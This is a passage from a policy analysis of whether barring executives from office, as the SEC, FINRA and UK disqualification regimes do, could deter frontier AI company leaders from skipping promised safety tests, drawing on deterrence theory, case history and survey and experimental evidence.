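The SEC described the 133 bars in 2023 as the most in a decade and the 124 in 2024 as the second most. The number of bars hardly changed in 2025, although the SEC brought only 456 actions, the fewest in at least 20 years. Bars rose from 27 per 100 standalone actions in 2023 to 39 in 2025. This rise looks like a shift towards punishing individuals, but part of it may be due to the delay between filing a case and barring someone. Courts often order bars years after the SEC files a case, so many of the people barred in 2025 were probably sued in busier years. The SEC also changed leadership partway through the year, and Cooley notes that it had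 filed 58% of the year's actions before the presidential inauguration in January.

Neither the SEC's headline figures for 2026 nor the table of principal results in WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) gives the number of officer and director bars. Other figures suggest the number may fall. The SEC charged at least one individual in two-thirds of its standalone actions in both 2025 and 2026, but it brought fewer actions in 2026, so cases against individuals fell from about 200 to 157. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that actions against public companies fell by 71% in 2026. The SEC's current leaders say they want to hold more individuals to account, but an executive at a large listed company would have had less reason to fear a case in 2026 than in 2023.

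The SEC's confidence that pursuing individuals deters fraud explains its policy but is not evidence of the policy's effects. JD Supra's *SEC FY 2025 Enforcement Results Reveal Changing Priorities* sets out the usual argument that penalties on companies may not change behaviour if the people responsible suffer little themselves. Cutler, who ran enforcement during the rise in bars after 2002, thought that holding firms liable could also have a significant deterrent effect, because misconduct often grows out of a firm's culture. But he refused to treat it as a substitute for pursuing individuals.

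### Breaking an SEC bar

A person who breaks a court-ordered bar risks being held in contempt, but the SEC has not always noticed violations. In 1996 Marlen Johnson accepted a bar to settle charges over a stock-manipulation scheme. He later became president, secretary and director of a public company, R&RX Group, and signed at least four of its reports to the SEC with his own name and title. The SEC took at least a year to find out, and did so only because somebody told it. In late 2002 it asked a court to hold Johnson in contempt.

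At that time, the SEC checked every company going public against its list of past offenders, but it checked the names in companies' regular reports only at random. It kept no count of violations, and the lawyer who handled the Johnson case said he had no idea how often people broke their bars. Large companies are a better safeguard, since they usually run background checks and would be embarrassed to hire a barred executive.

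### The settlement with Elon Musk

The SEC's best-known attempt to remove a chief executive was its 2018 case against Elon Musk, who kept his job as head of Tesla. On 7 August, Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him for fraud on 27 September, alleging that he had not discussed the key terms of such a deal with any source of funding. It asked the court to bar him from serving as an officer or director of any public company.

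Tesla's shares fell by about 14% the next day. The day after that, the SEC announced a settlement, in which Musk neither admitted nor denied the allegations. He agreed to step down as chair of Tesla's board for three years and to pay $20 million. Tesla paid another $20 million. It also agreed to appoint an independent chair and two new independent directors, and to oversee what Musk published about the company. Musk remained chief executive and kept his seat on the board. When trading resumed, the shares recovered most of their losses.

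This was a bar under the general definition, because Musk made a binding promise not to hold a particular post. But it covered only one post at one company and did not affect his control of SpaceX, his rocket company, which was private at the time.

Robyn Denholm, already a Tesla director, took over as chair from Musk in November 2018, and Musk did not return to the role when the three years ended. One of the two new independent directors was Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, who had recently described Musk as a close friend. Musk continued to run the company day to day and remained its largest shareholder, so it is doubtful that the new chair had much power to overrule him.

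The settlement did not end the dispute over his posts. In February 2019 Musk wrote that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year, without first getting the approval that the SEC believed he needed. The SEC asked the court to hold him in contempt. In April the two sides settled again, agreeing that a securities lawyer had to approve his statements in advance on a list of subjects, including production figures and possible mergers. Musk later asked the courts to release him from the arrangement, but they refused.

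Musk's conduct in 2019 suggests that a $20 million fine and the loss of the chair did not make him very cautious, but nobody knows how he would have behaved after a full bar. The threat of a bar may well have helped produce a settlement within two days, though the fall in the share price was also a strong reason to settle.

Investors, whom the SEC was supposed to protect, plainly thought that Tesla was worth much less without Musk. Jay Clayton, the SEC's chairman, acknowledged in his statement on the settlement that the skills and support of certain individuals can be important to a company's success. A chief executive who seems irreplaceable can therefore expect some leniency, and investors regard the leaders of several frontier AI companies in much the same way. If a bar were meant to protect the public from a dangerous product, the regulator would probably still hear the argument that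 leniency protects shareholders, but the argument would be weaker.

### FINRA's bars and expulsions

FINRA controls who can work in the brokerage industry. Almost every firm that trades securities on behalf of the public has to belong to it, and more than 600,000 people have registered through those firms, most of them after passing exams. An expelled firm can no longer trade for the public, and a barred person usually can't hold any job at a member firm, even a clerical one.

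FINRA can bar someone for breaking its own rules, including a broad rule that requires "just and equitable principles of trade", and unlike the SEC, it does not need to prove fraud. It barred John Saad, a regional director at a brokerage, for false expense claims for a mobile phone and a business trip that never happened. He challenged the bar for more than a decade, until the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it in 2020. Tierney's concern about proportionality is easy to understand here, since no customer lost money.

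FINRA also uses the bar to make people cooperate. As a private body it cannot issue subpoenas, but its rules require anyone who works for a member firm, or has recently left one, to answer its questions. FINRA can suspend a person who ignores a request, and the suspension becomes a bar if they do nothing about it for three months. Some of the people it bars have therefore never had a hearing on the original suspicion. They may have been leaving broking anyway and decided that answering was not worth the trouble. An AI regulator with a similar power could get evidence without first proving that anything went wrong, but only from executives who wanted to stay in the industry.

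Many cases end in a settlement. In a contested case, a panel decides first, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. A barred person or expelled firm can then appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal appeals court. An appeal to the SEC automatically suspends most FINRA sanctions, but bars and expulsions have traditionally stayed in force while the SEC considers the case.

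### Statutory disqualification and the way back

Under federal law, a bar also triggers statutory disqualification, which excludes a person from the brokerage industry unless regulators make an exception. Other triggers include any felony conviction in the past ten years and some court injunctions over securities violations. An executive who loses a fraud case to the SEC may therefore be excluded from the brokerage industry even if FINRA never brought a case.

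A disqualified person can return only if a member firm applies to employ them, normally with a plan to supervise them more closely than other staff. FINRA considers how serious the misconduct was, what the person has done since and how well the firm can supervise its staff. The SEC can review the decision. Few firms have much reason to go through this for an ordinary broker, so a bar with no end date is usually permanent in practice. This caution has some basis, since studies find that brokers with past misconduct are much more likely than other brokers to commit misconduct in the future.

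An SEC officer and director bar is easier to return from. A fixed-term bar expires automatically, and the person can serve again without anyone's permission. Someone with a lifetime bar can ask the court to lift it, and Barnard argues that courts should be open to such requests.

### *Alpine Securities* and review before expulsion

Expulsion raises a constitutional problem because FINRA is private but uses power that comes from federal law. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a small Utah brokerage that had raised its account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. The panel also ordered Alpine to stop some of its practices in the meantime. FINRA later accused Alpine of ignoring that order and started a fast-track proceeding that could have expelled the firm at once, and Alpine sued.

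In November 2024, the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine through the fast-track proceeding until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The court reasoned that an expelled brokerage would probably close before the SEC could review its case. That would leave the final decision to a private body, which the Constitution probably does not allow. But the court let the proceeding continue.

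The ruling was preliminary and fairly narrow. It concerned a firm's expulsion in a fast-track case and did not decide whether the SEC must also review a bar on a person before it takes effect. A barred broker could make a similar argument, since a career can also collapse during a long appeal. But a person can return to work after winning, while a closed firm has usually lost its customers and staff for good. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

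*Alpine* would complicate any attempt to copy FINRA for AI. A private standards body of the kind Hassabis proposed could test models and publish the results without much difficulty. But if Congress gave it the power to expel a developer from the market, a government agency would probably have to review the decision before it took effect, which would make the sanction slower than its supporters might hope.

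### FINRA's numbers, and how the two regimes compare

FINRA bars more people than the SEC does, though the number fell by more than half between 2016 and 2020. Its annual statistics show 517 people barred and 24 firms expelled in 2016, 348 people and six firms in 2019, and 246 people and two firms in 2020. The people barred in 2020 were about four in every 10,000 registered. As with the UK figures, the counts alone do not explain the decline. FINRA very rarely expels firms and is far more likely to remove a person and leave the firm in business.

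| | SEC officer and director bar | FINRA bar |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive one | Anyone who commits securities fraud and is unfit to serve | People who work, or recently worked, for a member firm |
| What it closes | Officer and director posts at reporting companies | Usually every job at every member firm |
| What it leaves open | Private companies, junior posts, share ownership | Work outside broking, including running a listed company |
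| Who decides | A federal court or the SEC | FINRA, with appeals to the SEC and the courts |
| Length | A fixed term or life | Usually no end date |
| Way back | The term ends, or the bar is lifted on request | A member firm applies to employ the person |

A FINRA bar shuts a broker out of a licensed occupation, so the broker has to find another line of work. An SEC bar does less to a founder who is happy to run a private company, where the founder can use the same skills and contacts and even hold the same job title. The effect of an SEC bar therefore depends heavily on how much a leader needs the public markets, and it becomes a more serious threat to the head of an AI company once the company lists its shares.

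## What deterrence theory predicts

A bar can deter only leaders who would mind it, but their dislike of it is not enough. In the standard economic model of deterrence, people also weigh how likely the sanction is and what they stand to gain by breaking the rule. Akanmidu (2017), in *The Deterrence Theory*, traces the idea to the eighteenth-century writers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, and its revival to the economist Gary Becker in 1968. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, starts from people who are neutral about risk, meaning that a 10% chance of losing $100 bothers them as much as a certain loss of $10. A threat deters such a person when

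*p* × *L* > *G*

where:

- *G* is the personal gain, meaning whatever the leader gets from breaking the rule that they would not get from keeping it. It can include a bonus, a rise in the value of their shares and the satisfaction of beating a rival.
- *L* is the personal loss, measured as the most the leader would pay to avoid the sanction. For a bar it includes lost pay, power and reputation. If the board would have dismissed the leader anyway, only the further loss from the bar counts.
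- *p* is the probability of the sanction, as the leader sees it. Someone has to notice the violation, an authority has to take up the case and prove the leader's part in it, and a court or regulator has to choose this sanction. If each of those four steps has a 70% chance, the probability of the sanction is only about 24%.

Akanmidu writes that punishment deters mainly through its certainty, speed and severity. Certainty is *p*, and severity is *L*. Speed also affects *L*, because most people care less about a loss in ten years than about the same loss tomorrow.

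### A worked example

In an invented example, a chief executive who owns 2% of a company gains $20 million by skipping a test that the company promised to run. A $1 million fine on the company, even if it were certain, would cost the executive $20,000, a thousandth of the gain. If the executive would pay $200 million to avoid being barred from office, a bar deters if its probability exceeds 10%. If the executive would pay only $30 million, perhaps because retirement is near, the probability has to exceed about 67%.

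| Sanction | Cost to the executive | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million corporate fine | $20,000 | Cannot deter |
| $1 billion corporate fine | $20 million | Only equals the gain, even if certain |
| $2 billion corporate fine | $40 million | Over 50% |
| Bar valued at $30 million | $30 million | Over 67% |
| Bar valued at $200 million | $200 million | Over 10% |

The bar looks much stronger than the first fine partly because that fine is small. A fine of 10% of turnover, as in ControlAI's bill, would be $2 billion for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. That would deter the executive more than the $30 million bar.

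Delay weakens the deterrent. If the bar comes five years after the gain and the executive discounts future losses by 10% a year, the $200 million loss is equivalent to about $124 million at the time of the gain, and the probability of a bar must be about 16% to deter. The $30 million loss shrinks to less than $19 million, which would not deter the executive even if the bar were certain.

A barred leader can also lose money on their own shares. Tesla's shares fell 14% after the SEC sued Musk. If the invented company were worth $50 billion, the same fall would take $140 million off the executive's 2% stake, on paper.

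### Why a fine on the company may miss its leader

Shareholders bear a corporate fine in proportion to what they own, so a leader who owns 2% of the company bears only 2% of the fine. Steinbuch (2012), in *The Executive Internalization Approach to High Risk Corporate Behavior*, argues that executives who sell dangerous products keep much of the short-term profit and leave shareholders with the later cost.

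Shareholders who expect to pay for a company's fine have a reason to discipline the people who run it. If they could do so well enough, the law would need only to fine the company. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives an example in which the employer cannot discipline a worker enough. The worker might cause a $500,000 accident. Taking care costs the worker $2,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%. The most the employer can do is withhold the worker's pay, about $32,000. Cutting the chance of losing that by three percentage points is worth less than $1,000, so the worker does not take care. If the state adds a $100,000 fine on the worker, the same reduction is worth about $4,000, and the worker takes care.

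In this example, the employer is also better off. It has to pay the worker about $1,000 more to compensate for the risk of being fined, but its expected cost for wages and damages falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Shareholders could therefore have good reason to want personal sanctions on the people they employ.

Dismissal has a similar limit as a threat to a chief executive, because unlike a bar it hurts less when another employer is waiting.

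Discipline also depends on the company wanting to stop the violation. *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification* (Mullin and Snyder, 2005) models misconduct that is profitable for the company and that employees commit only because their pay rewards it. If the fine is smaller than the company's profit from the misconduct, the company has no reason to discipline anyone. Discipline is even less likely where a founder controls the board.

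A larger fine adds deterrence only if the company can pay it. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* argues that no frontier AI company could cover the damage from a big enough catastrophe, and cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A company with $500 billion in assets could pay about 3% of that. Once the damage exceeds a company's assets, a worse disaster would cost it nothing more. Friedman's remedy would make the other frontier companies pay the rest, which would give them a reason to watch each other, but it includes no personal sanctions.

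Inability to pay matters less if the law punishes skipping a safety test, without waiting for a disaster. Shavell points out that such a penalty need only match the expected harm. If skipping the test creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $16 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $16 billion, which a very large company could pay. Legislators might not allow a fine that high. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) treat prison as a second-best option when legal limits or a person's assets keep fines too low, and the same reasoning could apply to barring leaders from office. But a bar is also a limited penalty, because a leader can lose only one career, however large the harm.

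Fines also tend to come late. Stephan's *Disqualification Orders for Directors Involved in Cartels* found that in European cartel cases decided between 2008 and 2010, the fine came on average more than five years after the cartel ended. Appeals could add up to six years. By then the organisers might have moved to another company, retired or died, leaving the current shareholders and staff to pay. A chief executive who has sold their shares loses nothing from a later fine.

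An authority can still bar someone who has changed companies, but imposing a bar often takes years, as the UK record shows. Stephan accepts that a bar deters less when the director is close to retirement, and after a long investigation the director will be closer to retirement when the bar starts.

### What a company or its insurer can pay for

Other shareholders pay most of a corporate fine, a problem that fining the leader personally would avoid. In theory, a personal fine is also better than a bar. Shavell argues that the law should generally take all the money it can from an offender before turning to other penalties, because a fine only transfers money while prison uses up resources. Bars cost little to impose, but Stephan notes that they remove capable managers and their expertise from the economy. A $200 million personal fine would deter the executive in the example as effectively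 as the $200 million bar and would keep a manager in the industry, though this is an advantage only if that manager is not the source of the danger.

A fine may not deter a manager if someone else pays it. Most American states let companies reimburse managers for legal costs, settlements, judgments and fines, according to Mullin and Snyder. Delaware gives companies broad freedom to do this directly or through insurance. Mullin and Snyder cite a 2002 survey in which 98% of US firms with more than 500 shareholders had directors' and officers' insurance. State laws exclude wilful crimes, but this exclusion may be weak in practice because some federal crimes require little proof of intent and companies do not have to report the payments to the government. In response, the SEC has made defendants in some settlements promise not to seek reimbursement or insurance for their fines.

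A company can pay a leader's lawyers to fight a bar, but it cannot buy back the leader's right to hold office. The OECD's *Director Disqualification and Bidder Exclusion in Competition Enforcement* (2022) says more cautiously that a company cannot "fully and directly" indemnify a disqualified director.

A company can indirectly offset much of what a leader loses by being barred. Stephan mentions generous severance and early retirement, and recalls that British Airways promoted an executive who was awaiting trial for price fixing (prosecutors later dropped the case). In the example, a $15 million severance payment would halve the $30 million loss from the bar. The loss would then be smaller than the gain from breaking the rule, so even a certain bar would not deter. Extra pay in advance does not reduce what a leader has to lose if they receive it whether or not they break the rule.

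Legislators could forbid companies to pay their managers' fines, but Mullin and Snyder find that this usually does more harm than good, because courts sometimes punish honest companies by mistake and managers are less able than shareholders to bear that risk. Mullin and Snyder find one good use for such a ban, which is to get managers to give evidence against the company. A reduced fine matters little to a manager whose employer would have paid it. Bars from office have the same drawback and the same use. Honest leaders cannot pass on the risk of a wrongful bar, but an authority can offer guilty leaders a shorter bar in return for evidence, which they have good reason to accept.

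### Leaders who may not be deterred

A bar may deter leaders less if they are very rich and do not need another salary, or if they are about to retire and have few working years to lose. The OECD adds that a bar may have little effect on people who can work abroad or stay at the same company in another role. Wealth may matter less than it seems, though, because someone with billions who still goes to work every day presumably wants something other than pay, such as control over an important technology. Unlike a fine, a bar might take that away.

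How well a ban deters a leader depends on what they keep. Suppose a barred leader holds on to their shares, advises a compliant successor, and so retains 60% of what they valued in the job. The $200 million loss falls to $80 million, and the probability of a ban needed to deter them rises from 10% to 25%. Swedish law limits this kind of influence by prohibiting a disqualified person from holding most of the voting rights in any company, according to the OECD.

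A leader who thinks their company must build powerful AI before a less careful rival does may value an early release at far more than $20 million. If that belief adds $150 million, for a total gain of $170 million, a bar that represents a $200 million loss deters the leader only when the chance of being barred exceeds 85%. But the bar would also remove the leader from the mission, which increases the loss. This added loss is larger for a leader who thinks the work would go badly without them than for one who trusts their colleagues to finish it.

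Arlen and Kornhauser doubt that people make such calculations. They cite psychological research showing that people make most ethical decisions quickly and by intuition. People usually act in their own interest and find a way to keep thinking of themselves as ethical. Companies make this easier by encouraging loyalty to the team, so that breaking the law feels like helping others. A mission to benefit humanity could presumably have the same effect. Answering a similar objection, Akanmidu argues that directors tend to be educated and that their work trains them to weigh costs and benefits. The model therefore fits them better than it fits most offenders, but this does not show that they weigh their own misconduct as carefully.

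A successor may also decide the same way as the leader who was barred. This is plausible if the company's own incentives produce the misconduct, as in Mullin and Snyder's model. This objection is stronger against incapacitation than against deterrence, because the successor faces the threat of a bar too. If every leader in the industry faced that threat, the gain from cheating might even shrink. Friedman describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company cuts corners because it cannot trust its rivals to be careful. An executive who expects rivals to finish their tests has less to lose by doing the same. Rivals in countries without such a law would weaken this effect.

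### Over-deterrence

A threat of punishment can also discourage desirable conduct, which economists call over-deterrence. Shavell gives the example of a lost hiker who fears punishment and so does not break into an empty cabin to phone for help. If authorities punished only people at fault, even a very harsh sanction would not discourage good conduct. But authorities are likely to misjudge fault in AI, because experts disagree about how dangerous a model is and a reasonable decision may look reckless after a disaster.

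Leaders might protect themselves with paperwork, such as extra sign-offs, outside opinions and reports written mainly for a future tribunal. Some of this would make companies safer, but the rest would take up the time of people who could be running tests.

A bar could do harm if it led leaders to avoid bad news. When a bar depends on what a leader knew, the leader is safer not asking about problems, and staff may learn to keep warnings out of writing. The OECD notes that a rule covering what the leader should have known removes much of the advantage of not asking.

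Leaders who know about a problem may still hide it. The OECD warns that the threat of disqualification can discourage directors from reporting cartels, and recommends protecting those who come forward. Stephan thinks the UK took this protection too far, because directors could join a cartel knowing they would avoid disqualification if they co-operated after the authority caught them. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on professional firms might also make them less willing to look for misconduct among their own staff.

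The risk of being barred might lead some able people to refuse leadership jobs. The OECD is most worried about strict liability, which would punish directors without proof of fault and could make them too cautious or put them off serving. People with good alternatives give up the least by refusing, so the remaining candidates might be less able or less worried about risk. Studies of directors' careers could show whether this happens. Higher pay would offset some of the effect, but a narrow offence would probably help more, because a leader can be much surer of avoiding a bar for signing a false safety report than one for poor judgement about risk.

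### When authorities rarely catch violations

Shavell's rule sets the penalty at the harm divided by the probability of punishment, so an offender with a 25% chance of being punished should pay four times the harm. As that chance falls, the required penalty soon becomes impossible to impose. If the executive in the example had only a 1% chance of being sanctioned, being barred would have to cost them the equivalent of more than $2 billion, or the corporate fine would have to exceed $100 billion.

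A low chance of punishment weakens bars more than corporate fines, because the authority must also prove that the leader was responsible. Suppose an authority discovers 20% of skipped tests and can prove the leader's responsibility in 40% of those cases. The company then has a 20% chance of being fined, but the leader has only an 8% chance of being barred, which is too low for even the $200 million bar to deter. Coffee (2022) believes that executives can be deterred, but finds that senior ones are much harder to identify and prosecute.

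AI could make it even harder to prove a leader's fault. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, notes that an AI system may cause harm that nobody intended or foresaw. Petrin thinks the law may eventually hold companies accountable with little regard to their managers' personal fault. Fault is easier to prove when a company skips tests or makes false reports.

Longer bars may not make up for a low chance of being barred. Shavell observes that much of the pain of prison can come from the shame of being sent there at all, so doubling the sentence less than doubles the loss. A bar could work the same way, because AI moves so fast that five years away might end a career, and another ten would add little. Doubling the chance of a five-year bar would then deter more than doubling its length. Fluet and Mungan similarly find that the likelihood of punishment can matter more than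 its severity when people care about their reputations.

The model therefore gives authorities a strong reason to invest in detection. Arlen and Kornhauser argue that officials rarely discover corporate misconduct by themselves and that companies are much better placed to do so. They propose rewarding companies that report violations and provide evidence against the individuals responsible. Coffee sees a similar purpose in corporate criminal liability. Fining companies and barring their leaders can therefore support each other. A company that fears a large fine may hand over the evidence needed to bar its leader, although this works badly if the leader decides what the company reports.

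Incapacitation depends less than deterrence on the chance of being caught. Shavell (2015), in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation*, finds that incapacitation may bring benefits however low the probability of a sanction. If an authority catches one reckless leader in twenty, a bar can still stop that leader from doing more harm, even if it doesn't deter the other nineteen.

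## What managers say and do in surveys and experiments

The hardest number to estimate in the deterrence model is what a leader would give up to avoid a bar. Researchers can try to estimate it by asking managers. Most British research of this kind concerns competition law, under which a court can disqualify a director whose company breaks the rules. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the competition authority that the CMA later replaced, commissioned much of this research and had an interest in the results. The magazine The Lawyer described one favourable report as a strong bargaining tool for the OFT in its budget talks with the Treasury.

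### Two rankings of sanctions

The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 202 UK companies and 234 competition lawyers in London and Brussels in 2007. The Office of Fair Trading's *Drivers of Compliance and Non-compliance with Competition Law* (2010) reproduces the results. Companies ranked disqualification second as a deterrent, behind criminal penalties but ahead of fines. Lawyers also ranked criminal penalties first, but put fines above disqualification.

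London Economics (2011) surveyed more than 500 large companies, 300 small and medium-sized ones, and a small group of specialist legal advisers. Companies ranked reputational damage and criminal sanctions highest, followed closely by fines. The advisers ranked fines first, followed by criminal sanctions and leniency, which reduces the penalties for companies that confess. London Economics does not name disqualification among the leading factors for either group.

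| Rank | Companies, 2007 | Lawyers, 2007 | Companies, 2011 | Legal advisers, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal penalties | Criminal penalties | Reputational damage | Fines |
| 2 | Disqualification | Fines | Criminal sanctions | Criminal sanctions |
| 3 | Adverse publicity | Disqualification | Fines | Leniency policy |
| 4 | Fines | Adverse publicity | – | – |
| 5 | Private damages claims | Private damages claims | – | – |

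The 2007 survey is direct evidence that companies think a bar deters more than a corporate fine. Stephan suggests that lawyers disagreed because most large firms can absorb a fine and treat it as a cost. That would explain why companies ranked fines low, but not why lawyers disagreed, since they presumably knew it too. Lawyers may also have known how rarely individuals were punished. Companies feared disqualification and prison most, although at the time of the survey the OFT had never obtained a disqualification under its competition powers and nobody had gone to prison for the UK's cartel offence.

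The ranking also depends on how large the fines were. In 2009 London Economics found that the OFT's fines were 65% to 75% lower than those of the other authorities it examined. Companies that faced heavier fines might have ranked fines higher. The ranking also doesn't show whether disqualification was far ahead of fines in 2007 or only just ahead.

Companies ranked bad publicity third in the first survey and first in the second. The law firm McGuireWoods also highlighted this in its *EU Competition Law Compliance Update* (2011), which described reputational damage as a bigger worry than fines. The OFT's 2009 decision to fine 103 construction companies for bid-rigging may have contributed to the rise. Stephan recounts that local authorities then blacklisted firms named in the decision, until the OFT advised against excluding them automatically. But the two surveys used different samples, so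 the change may not reflect a real shift in opinion.

The categories also overlap, because fines and disqualifications both bring bad publicity. If executives fear disqualification mainly because it would disgrace them, a published finding that names the person responsible might deter them nearly as well.

Researchers also used these surveys to estimate how many violations each case prevents. The CMA's literature review, *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work* (2017), found survey estimates ranging from 4.6 to 28 cartels deterred for each one caught. Veljanovski (2014) concluded that the survey evidence for the OFT's deterrent effect was "flawed and not credible". Even if accurate, these estimates measure the effect of enforcement as a whole, not of disqualification alone.

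### What compliance staff say about their bosses

Between November 2009 and February 2010, the OFT interviewed in-house lawyers and compliance specialists at 22 larger businesses. All described damage to reputation as the overriding reason to comply. All also considered fines of up to 10% of global turnover important, though most thought reputation mattered more.

Most said that people in their companies worried about criminal penalties and disqualification, and that mentioning these was a good way to get an executive's attention. One said that when someone's personal reputation is at stake, "that makes them think twice, without doubt". Others doubted that more disqualifications would improve compliance much, because directors would add procedures to protect themselves. According to Stephan, the Institute of Directors, which represents the people who would be disqualified, told the OFT that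 competition disqualifications did not deter at all.

This evidence is second-hand, since the interviewees were mostly describing what frightened other people. It also comes from companies that already had compliance programmes, and three of these companies had approached the OFT themselves. A company whose managers saw competition law as something to evade would have had little reason to take part.

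The interviews are more useful for understanding how pressure on leaders might affect the rest of a company. Every interviewee said that compliance depended on a clear commitment from senior management. Many warned that staff with demanding targets could take any ambiguity as permission to break the rules. If they are right, threatening to bar the chief executive could influence many people who would never face a bar themselves.

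Employers, as well as the state, can impose personal consequences. All the companies told staff that they could lose their jobs for breaking competition law, and some could withhold a senior manager's bonus if that manager's unit broke it.

The effect of an investigation can also wear off. One interviewee said an investigation at first made colleagues more aware of the law, but as it went on they came to see each new step as "just another information request".

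### A cartel game played for money

Managers risk nothing by saying that they fear a sanction, so London Economics ran an online experiment with real money, which Damgaard, Duke and colleagues describe in *The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence*. The 93 participants were owners, managing directors or people responsible for compliance who had volunteered from among the 809 respondents to the wider survey. Each made three choices, which took about six minutes in total.

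Participants could take a safe £120 or choose a risky option that represented joining a cartel. The risky option paid £120 plus a bonus if it went well, and £120 minus a fine if it went badly. It also took between £40 and £80 from another person, who represented consumers and had no say. The researchers varied the fine from £30 to £120 and set the chance of paying it at either one-third or two-thirds. They left either the bonus or the fine blank, and participants could name the amount at which they would switch, always choose the safe option, or always choose the risky one. Three people, drawn at random, received what they had earned.

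Someone who is neutral about risk and faces a one-in-three chance of a £60 fine should want a bonus of more than £30. On average, participants wanted much more than this calculation implied. They also asked for more when the fine was larger or more likely, as deterrence theory predicts, but the evidence for both effects was weak, with p-values of about 0.09 and 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Doubling the expected fine from £20 to £40 did not significantly change the average bonus they asked for.

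In eight of the nine versions of the task, only 24% to 35% of participants said their choice depended on the size of the bonus or fine. The rest always took the safe option or always took the risky one. Damgaard and colleagues regard the committed risk-takers as the biggest challenge for competition authorities. Some of the cautious participants may have been trying to make a good impression, since they knew the study was for the OFT.

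Most surprisingly, 47.5% of participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about competition law chose the risky option, compared with 17.9% of the others. The Competition Law Blog (2012) suggested a link with the wider survey, in which lawyers thought that authorities were fairly unlikely to detect violations. That can't fully explain the result, because the experiment stated the odds and described the choices in neutral terms. Perhaps people who know the law well tend to work in businesses where legal risk is routine. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that having good lawyers would make a frontier AI company's leaders cautious.

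The experiment did not test a bar from office. Participants could lose up to £120 from a game, but not their careers or their standing with colleagues. A future experiment could come closer by excluding people caught in one round from all later rounds, so that they lose the chance to earn more.

### Directors who had been through it

Andrew Hicks, a law lecturer, surveyed insolvency practitioners and disqualified directors in the late 1990s. His *Disqualifying the unqualified* (1999) reports that most people disqualified over failed companies had owned and managed small businesses, and that disqualification worked least well on them. They could generally find other work or go back into business in their own names, without a company.

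Disqualification was a much greater threat to career executives and directors with professional qualifications, who had a reputation and status to protect. Hicks thought they were more likely to respond by adopting proper standards. But the overall deterrent effect was weak, because directors did not see disqualification as a significant sanction. As Stephan recounts, the research found that the threat had little effect on how directors ran their businesses. The replies suggested that disqualified people violated their bans fairly often and saw little risk of getting caught.

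The low odds of disqualification help to explain this indifference. Hicks estimated that there were perhaps three million directors, of whom the authorities disqualified one or two thousand a year. The threat to active managers was smaller than the official total suggested, because about a tenth of those disqualified were already excluded as bankrupts and a growing number were inactive directors, such as spouses, who had no plans to run a company.

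A survey of disqualified directors is a biased measure of deterrence because it reaches only people whom the threat of disqualification failed to deter. Insolvency practitioners have a similarly partial view, since they deal mainly with companies that have failed. Hicks's surveys are therefore better evidence of how disqualification affects the people disqualified than of how many people it deters.

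The founder of a frontier AI company has something in common with both of Hicks's groups. Like a career executive, the founder depends on a reputation with investors and staff. Like an owner-manager, the founder may be used to starting businesses and have no employer to answer to. But an owner-manager's main way around disqualification is to trade without a company, as a builder can, and nobody could easily raise the money to train a frontier model that way.

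### Who hears about it

Many company directors have long been unaware of disqualification, and the government blames this ignorance for the sanction's weak deterrent effect. Stephan cites evidence from the 1990s that only 58% of UK company directors had heard of the disqualification law. In a later survey for the Insolvency Service, SPA Future Thinking (2012) found that company directors were the group least likely to know about each of the agency's sanctions.

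Directors still seemed to know little about disqualification a decade later. For the Insolvency Service's *Confidence in the Regime 2022 to 2023* (2023), researchers interviewed 45 people, including six disqualified directors. They recruited only four directors of solvent companies, even after offering £50 each. Those who did not want to take part most often said they knew too little about the regime. The thesis *Director Liability In Insolvent Companies* argues that disqualification fails to deter largely because of this lack of awareness. It argues that most directors could be deterred if they knew about the threat, though true rogues probably could not.

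Businesses seem much more likely to hear of enforcement in their own industry than outside it. DotEcon's *CMA Evaluation of CA98 cases* (2018) reports a telephone survey about four competition cases, covering 400 businesses in the industries concerned and 200 in related ones. In the industries concerned, about 40% to 50% of respondents knew that a violation had taken place. But 87% of light-fittings businesses had not heard of a similar case in bathroom fittings, and the same share of bathroom-fittings businesses had not heard of the light-fittings case. This surprised DotEcon because the CMA had publicised the two cases together.

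Most businesses in each of the four industries thought the case had made detection or prosecution more likely, even in the mobility-scooter industry, where the OFT had imposed no fines. A case can apparently make managers more wary by showing that the authority is watching, even if it brings no penalty. DotEcon warned against applying its results widely, and none of its four cases involved a cartel.

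Frontier AI is a tiny industry whose leaders follow one another closely, so if an authority barred one of them, the others would know within hours. But existing bars on stockbrokers and small-business owners may mean very little to AI leaders.

### Price-fixing and broken safety promises

Nearly all the OFT's interviewees said that most businesspeople in their companies knew that fixing prices with competitors was wrong and possibly criminal. They had more trouble with rules that seemed less obviously right or were hard to interpret. A published safety promise has features of both kinds of rule. It is in writing, and the chief executive has probably approved it. But few people sincerely believe that price-fixing is good for customers, whereas an executive may sincerely believe that a promised test is pointless, or that a delay would help a more reckless rival, and so may be less afraid of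 exposure.

Cartels also depend on secrecy. An AI company launches its model in public, although outsiders may not know which tests it skipped. If the company claims to have run those tests, its conduct is much like a cartel's, because it is hidden, plainly dishonest and possibly recorded in internal documents. The survey evidence applies best to such cases, and much less well when a company openly weakens its safety framework and then releases the model.

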